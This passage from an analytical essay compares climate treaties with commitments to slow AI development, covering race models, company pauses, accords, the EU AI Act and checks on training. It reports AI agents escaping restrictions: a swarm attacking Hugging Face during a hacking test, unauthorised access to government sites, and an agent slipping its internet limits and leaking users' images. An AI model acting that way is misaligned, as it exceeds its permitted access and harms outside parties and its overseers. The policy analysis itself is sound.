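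Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level under the Kyoto Protocol, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that leaving would save about C$14 billion, mostly the cost of buying other countries' spare permits. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the commitment period ended, and Canada faced no penalty.

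All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen calculated in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that together these countries beat their emissions targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But the researchers attributed about 2.2 billion of those tonnes to "hot air", the spare permits that Russia, Ukraine and other countries held because their industries had collapsed after communism.

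Kyoto probably changed some behaviour. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), compared countries with and without targets and estimated that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. It did not reduce the emissions from what people there consumed, because they imported more goods from countries without targets. A treaty that binds only some countries can therefore shift emissions to other countries without reducing the total.

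Negotiators tried the opposite approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nearly every country joined, and each sets its own target. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet the pledge, and its compliance committee has no power to punish countries. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and left again in January 2026.

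### Why the ozone treaty worked better

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs and similar chemicals, which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

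Members agreed not to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later extended the ban to some products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Rich countries also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

But ozone was also an easier problem. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it and a few competitors could expect to sell the substitutes. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), quotes an American government estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion. In the ten-country model's terms, the most powerful country's cost was far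 below 1, so it had reason to cut its emissions regardless of what the others did.

The treaty has also survived a serious breach. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the rise to eastern China by measuring the air downwind. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The breach lasted for years before anyone noticed, but the delay was tolerable because a few factories making cheap foam could not give China a lasting advantage.

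Here is how the three treaties compare on the five questions about commitments.

| | Kyoto | Paris | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | About 35 countries, without the United States or China | Nearly all countries, each to a target of its own; the United States has left | Every country |
| Can others see a breach in time? | Through national accounts, which took until 2015 to complete | Through national reports, but countries state their pledges in forms that are hard to compare | Through national reports and measurements of the air |
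| What does a breach cost? | Extra cuts later, which nobody can enforce | Embarrassment | Loss of trade and possibly of funding |
| How can a country leave? | With a year's notice | With a year's notice | With a year's notice, but it would then face the trade ban |
| What would have happened anyway? | Emissions in former communist countries had already collapsed | Clean energy would have become cheaper to some extent | The United States would have gained by acting alone, but many other countries would probably have used CFCs for longer |

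All three treaties let a country leave with a year's notice once it has been a member for a few years, so the exit clause does not explain why only Montreal has kept all its members. Montreal costs its members little, and leaving it would be expensive. But its trade ban has never been tested on a country for which the chemicals were as valuable as oil is to Saudi Arabia.

### Emissions and the summit in Antalya

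The UN Environment Programme's yearly report compares the emissions cuts governments have promised with the cuts needed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises the newest edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C, but the world will now exceed 1.5°C. Keeping the excess as small as possible would require cutting emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If every country met its pledge, the cuts would be only 5–8% and 11–15%.

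Existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Full delivery of the pledges, followed by similar efforts, would lead to 2.6°C. The previous edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's lead researchers, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

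When governments set their own climate targets, meeting them is weak evidence of effort. Six members of the G20, a group of large economies, will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. But Turkey's emissions rose by more in 2025 than those of any other country NDTV mentions except the United States. India's target, according to Mail & Guardian, only limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so its total emissions can keep rising.

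In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, without the political declaration that was its leaders' main goal. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia wanted to promote carbon capture, which traps emissions from burning such fuels, according to Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others then rejected a text that did not name fossil fuels. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains that decisions need consensus, so any one of nearly 200 countries can block them. A majority that wants restraint therefore cannot bind the rest, although a majority could do so in Hauser and colleagues' voting experiment.

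Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and says that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites sources in the summit's presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

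The lost declaration probably matters less than the headlines suggested. Business Standard reports that none was required and that most of these summits have not produced one. Countries agreed on 36 other items. A less publicized failure, over money for adapting to climate change, is more relevant to binding commitments. Governments had promised a year earlier to triple this money by 2035, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a baseline or a clear way to track progress. Until they do, nobody can show that a country has broken the promise.

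### What people do when disaster threatens

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (*PNAS*, 2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes cooperation easier. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all six lost everything with a probability they knew in advance.

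| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Average kept if all pay €20 | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The failures at 10% are unsurprising, since a group that paid nothing did better on average than one that reached the target, and at 50% it did equally well. The failures at 90% are harder to excuse, because everyone stood to gain from success. The ten groups at 90% raised about €118 on average, and several came close but still lost most of their savings. The students had no way to make binding promises, and some paid less than their share in the hope that others would make up the difference.

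In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups of ten would contribute enough chips to avoid a loss. Players could first propose a group target and make non-binding pledges of their own contributions. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew that 150 chips would be enough, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

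Suppose that missing the threshold costs each player €15 and that one more chip costs €1. If a group has 149 chips and knows it needs 150, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Each player then does better by not buying it, even though it is worth €1.50 to the ten of them together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore brings back the incentive to free-ride, which a known threshold removes as long as the others do their part.

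In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible tipping points and found that groups often avoided disaster once the range was small enough. Better science could therefore help governments cooperate even without stronger enforcement. But the 1.5°C limit is a political target, and scientists don't know exactly how much warming would cause an ice sheet to collapse. Rivals who wanted to stop competing before they permanently damaged the long-run future would know even less about where to stop.

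Students playing for €40 are poor stand-ins for governments, which can negotiate for years, make side payments and restrict trade. The experiments are more useful for isolating one cause at a time than for predicting how often treaties succeed.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (*PNAS*, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of real treaties and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, war, security and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve these other treaties. Provisions for openness, complaints or oversight did not have the same effect.

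Trade treaties have an advantage over other treaties because a country that breaks one can lose access to markets, and its partners can often withdraw the same benefit they gave. A treaty against torture cannot be enforced this way, since governments cannot sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing their own citizens. This contrast fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements well.

But governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already mean to comply. If so, adding it to a climate treaty would achieve less than hoped. Many of the studies also compare members with non-members, which can miss a benefit that everyone shares. If the Paris Agreement helped to make solar panels cheaper, countries outside it could buy the cheap panels too, and the comparison would show no effect. The Montreal Protocol, though successful, is also hard to study this way because every country has joined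 it.

Tougher penalties may also deter countries from joining. Barrett (2000) notes that states choose whether to join as well as whether to comply, so enforcement addresses only part of the problem. If Kyoto had imposed heavy fines, Canada might have cut its emissions, or it might have left sooner or never joined. A good agreement therefore has to make staying out unattractive before it punishes members. Barrett thinks negotiators could often do better, and that they struggle partly because they understand the problem poorly.

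### Climate clubs and border charges

William Nordhaus proposed such a design in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same low tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations with 15 regions, no useful coalition was stable without tariffs. Tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but even 10% tariffs were not enough at $100 a tonne.

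The ten-country model shows why small tariffs could work. A country saves 1.5 by staying out of a large treaty, so any penalty above 1.5 makes joining worthwhile. That is much less than the 7.5 each country gains when all ten cut emissions. But outsiders can still trade with each other, so the penalty depends on how many countries have joined. If each member's tariff reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.2, a country gains by joining only when at least eight others already belong, because eight tariffs reduce its payoff by 1.6 and seven by only 1.4. A club of ten would then be stable, but one that began with three or four members might never grow.

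Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. The United States or China could respond with its own tariffs, and club members would then have to decide how much trade they were willing to lose. Trade law would probably have to change as well. The Group of Seven rich democracies announced a "Climate Club" in 2022, but without the tariffs central to Nordhaus's proposal.

The European Union has adopted a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a charge on imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity based on the emissions from producing them. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, although importers will only start buying the certificates to pay it in 2027. It will grow until 2034 as European producers lose their free emissions permits. The EU deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home.

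That deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If a steelmaker will have to pay €100 either way, its own government would rather collect the money than let the EU collect it. Turkey, which sells much of its industrial output to Europe, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a market in emissions permits. This is some evidence that the charge is working, though Turkey had been discussing such a market for years.

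The charge is a much weaker penalty than a club's tariff. It depends on how each product is made, so a country does not escape it by joining the Paris Agreement or incur it by leaving. It leaves out most of an economy, including cars and the coal plants that heat homes. An exporter with one clean steelworks and four dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The EU presents the charge as a way to protect its own climate policy, and the charge may protect that policy well without changing much abroad.

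It has also made negotiations harder. Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries wanted the Antalya declaration to deal with the harm they expected from such measures. Many of these countries have contributed little to past emissions, and they believe the rich bloc taxing their exports is failing to provide the finance it owes. A penalty that only strong economies can impose may secure cooperation on terms that weaker ones regard as unfair, as Nash's theory of threats predicts.

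### What cheap solar power changed

Countries have changed their behaviour substantially without any threat of punishment. Mail & Guardian reports that since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as in the UN Environment Programme's scenarios from that year, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). At the earlier rate, emissions in 2025 would have been nearly 5 billion tonnes higher than the actual 58.4 billion.

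*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports the UN Environment Programme's view that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, but we can't tell how much of this would have happened without the agreement. Its pledges may have persuaded investors that governments would keep supporting solar and wind power. But Germany had been subsidising solar panels since long before 2015, and Chinese companies were already making them cheaply in huge numbers. The pandemic also contributed to the slower growth in emissions.

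Cheaper technology can remove the need for a treaty. In the ten-country model, if the cost of a cut falls from 2.5 to 0.9, every country gains by cutting emissions even if no other country does. Something close to this happened with CFCs in the United States, and it may be happening with solar power in sunny countries. A government that cannot get rivals to agree on restraint might therefore do more good by paying for research that lowers the cost of restraint for all of them.

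Falling costs have not been enough so far, and the world still burns more coal, oil and gas than it did in 2015. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, even though solar panels were available there too. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) attributes the rise partly to growing demand for electricity and partly to government policies, such as ordering coal plants to stay open and ending tax credits for wind and solar projects. Policy can also reduce emissions. Mail & Guardian reports a review of more than 220 policy evaluations in which carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with emissions 5% to 13% lower than they would have been otherwise.

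Bringing warming back to 1.5°C would also require countries to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently. At an illustrative price of $100 a tonne, that would cost $32 trillion. Solar panels spread because their owners get electricity from them, but someone who buries carbon dioxide earns nothing unless a government pays, and every other country shares the benefit. Countries would then be in the same situation as in the ten-country model with high costs.

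The same difficulty limits how far cheap substitutes could help rivals in a contest for power. People who want electricity don't much care whether it comes from coal or sunlight, but a state that wants to be stronger than its neighbour cannot gain that advantage from a technology that makes both equally strong.

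## What the AI race shows about binding commitments

Much of the value of a more capable AI system comes from having it before anyone else, so a developer that slows down for safety may lose the lead to a less careful rival. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said progress had become too fast to be safe, and some promised to slow down.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

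*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

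A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because giving up all its precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected utility by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so they choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

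Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
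| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race that depends heavily on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

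More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When they know every team's capability, the leader can work out how cautious it can be and still win. Its safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes no precautions if it has no lead.

These percentages are not forecasts, and Armstrong and colleagues' model omits a lot. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. But if a company's AI breaks into someone's computers, that company may lose customers or face a lawsuit, which gives it a selfish reason for caution. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that developers who skip precautions bear the risk personally. It also replaces the single contest with a series of development rounds, so the race can be short or long. The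 teams in the original model cannot inspect one another and face no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to take more care, but do not model how the teams would enforce the agreement.

### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals would keep racing if the winner's advantage were large, however terrible the possible catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

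A simple example shows how either could happen. Two powers each get 0.5 if both stop. In a race, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, even by one power alone, carries a 20% chance of a disaster that hits both. The table shows one power's expected payoff.

| Cost of a disaster to each power | Both stop | It races alone | It stops and its rival races | Both race |
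|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 40 | 0.5 | −7.2 | −8 | −7.6 |

If the loss from a disaster is 1, a power does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the loss is 4, a power whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. But if the rival is racing, stopping makes the power worse off by 0.4, whether the loss is 4 or 40. When one power is racing, the danger exists whether or not the second joins in, so the size of the danger doesn't affect the second power's choice. A greater danger can make a mutual stop self-enforcing, but only if each power expects the other to stop.

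The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose one racer creates a 10% risk of disaster and two create a 20% risk. A power that would lose 40 in a disaster would then do better to drop out even while its rival raced (an expected payoff of −4 rather than −7.6). This matters for the view that the United States should race because China will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises this view on its own terms of national self-interest, arguing that it faces severe problems even if another country is racing.

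### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

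The race model predicts something similar when teams know one another's capabilities, since the leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This may be true, but it was convenient for Anthropic, and in a close race every company could use the same argument at once. Rivals' conduct explains the rewrite better than any discovery about safety does. The old promise could not prevent the rewrite, because Anthropic had promised to follow a document that it could edit.

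### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause was short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

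OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes earlier incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites. In another, an agent found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say whether it had ended, and Webtekno reported that this was unclear.

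The accidents best explain both pauses. People had been giving OpenAI reasons for caution for years, but it stopped these projects only after its own agents had got out of control. It also had reason to fear lawsuits and new regulation, which would hurt mainly OpenAI, unlike the shared disaster in the race model. A shortage of computing power may have made pausing less expensive, because computers that are not training a new model can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so high.

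### The call to pace the frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet.

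He also says he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators matter because they could check whether the other promises are kept. Some bank supervisors similarly work alongside a bank's staff.

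His rivals answered quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman later said companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI had already started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run would be safe, before runs it expected to make a model much more capable.

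Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied a general slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its own model as responsible conduct. Meta had an interest in opposing a slowdown because it was behind the leaders and wanted to catch up. But he had a point, because companies do sometimes delay products that might embarrass them. However, the risk of embarrassment gives them much less reason to prevent harms that would fall mostly on others.

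The slowdown also suited Anthropic in some ways. It was one of the leaders and would keep its place if everyone slowed down equally. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing. But the argument could still be right, and Amodei may have believed it. What Anthropic gave up afterwards is better evidence of whether it was sincere.

### What the companies did next

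Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commentator thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. If so, both have kept the promise only in part. Still, the pledge spread from one company to its main rival within days. Competition favoured safety in this case, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

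Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company as saying that no security incident prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If two companies were three months apart, a six-week delay would use up half the lead. The delay is therefore a more credible signal than an essay, though Anthropic needed some time to improve its security anyway and will decide for itself when it has done enough.

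A third measure shows how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic seems to think it would lose too much by waiting at least 46 more days unless its rivals did the same.

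In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Even 90-day waits would add less than a year and a half.

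In a post published the same day, OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. This puts it in the position of a power in the example that does not know whether its rival has stopped.

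The post suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The post does not specify who would enforce the limits.

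*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree on the conditions in advance, hire a common auditor whose findings would bind them all, or be required to pause by law. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, which is the weakest of these arrangements. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, one leading company kept releasing models while two others held back.

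### The accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and other press reports describe commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It brought in Meta, but none of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

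The parties' interests explain the accord better than the arguments do. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The accord let him respond to public worry without slowing anyone down, and it gave the companies a good relationship with the White House while requiring little of them. Some companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it kept asking Congress for binding law.

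Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments have an interest in the channel, because one of them might mistake another country's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But neither gives up any power by using it, and even if the November exchange took place on time, talking would leave each side as free to race as before.

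A limit on AI development would be much harder to agree on. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants to deny it advanced chips. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The Decoder had made a related criticism of an earlier Amodei essay, in which cooperation mainly meant an alliance of democracies against autocracies. China has little reason to accept a pause that would leave it permanently behind, just as great powers have refused arms treaties that would have weakened them. The United States would find a pause less attractive if China used the time to catch up.

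### Laws with fines

Anthropic has itself argued that promises are not enough. In a statement about the 2025 Paris AI summit, it welcomed the safety plans of more than 16 companies but said that governments should enforce openness about them. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers also publish regular risk reports and have independent evaluators review them.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's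 ban on trade.

Such a fine might still be smaller than the gain from breaking the rules. Six weeks of that company's revenue would be about $5.8 billion, although a six-week delay to a new model would cost it only part of that. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents got loose during training and testing, so a law that mainly covers products may apply too late to prevent the accidents that worry Amodei most.

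California's 2025 law SB 53 comes closer to making a company's own promise binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million, or 0.002% of $50 billion, each time it violates that framework. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company's most ambitious promises may stay outside the framework the state can enforce. Illinois also chose penalties rather than pledges in its SB 315.

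Companies could face lawsuits as well as these fines, and Amodei wants them to remain liable even if they have obeyed every safety rule. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion took a risk that could do $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would still take too many risks. Liability therefore gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary break-ins but not enough reason to prevent a catastrophe.

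The five questions about commitments show how far apart these arrangements are.

| | Company pauses and evaluators | White House accord | US–China dialogue | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Only companies that made a promise | Six American companies, though not legally | Two governments, but no companies | Companies that offer the most capable models in Europe |
| Can others see a breach in time? | Perhaps, if evaluators get full access | Perhaps, if auditors are independent and publish what they find | Only if governments report their own incidents honestly | Often only after a model reaches the market |
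| What does a breach cost? | Embarrassment, and perhaps staff or customers | Embarrassment, and perhaps the president's goodwill | Worse relations | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the European market |
| How can a party leave? | By changing its policy, as Anthropic did in February | By ignoring it | By no longer taking part | By leaving the European market |
| What would have happened anyway? | Companies would have done some security work after the accidents | Leading companies already tested their models | Diplomats could have called each other | Companies would have done some tests but probably disclosed less |

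Only the AI Act has a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company, but the Act cannot bind a Chinese lab that sells nothing in Europe or a government that trains models for its own use.

### Checking limits on training

Great powers that wanted to limit AI would have to monitor each other's computers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could therefore count chips and find many large data centres in satellite pictures, but they would also have to know what the chips were being used for.

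In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a developer has trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots. A developer who had secretly trained something else would have trouble inventing a record that matched the snapshots.

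Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the necessary tools. Thorough testing matters because verification software can hide deliberate flaws, as in the program that won the Underhanded C Contest by accepting fake warheads as real.

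In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the limit.

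But better software would weaken any fixed limit. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four years after a limit was set, a permitted training run could produce a model that would have needed 64 times as much computing power at the start. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would cover more and more ordinary computers. A limit on training would also do nothing about gradual disempowerment by models already in use.

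### How far the nuclear comparison holds

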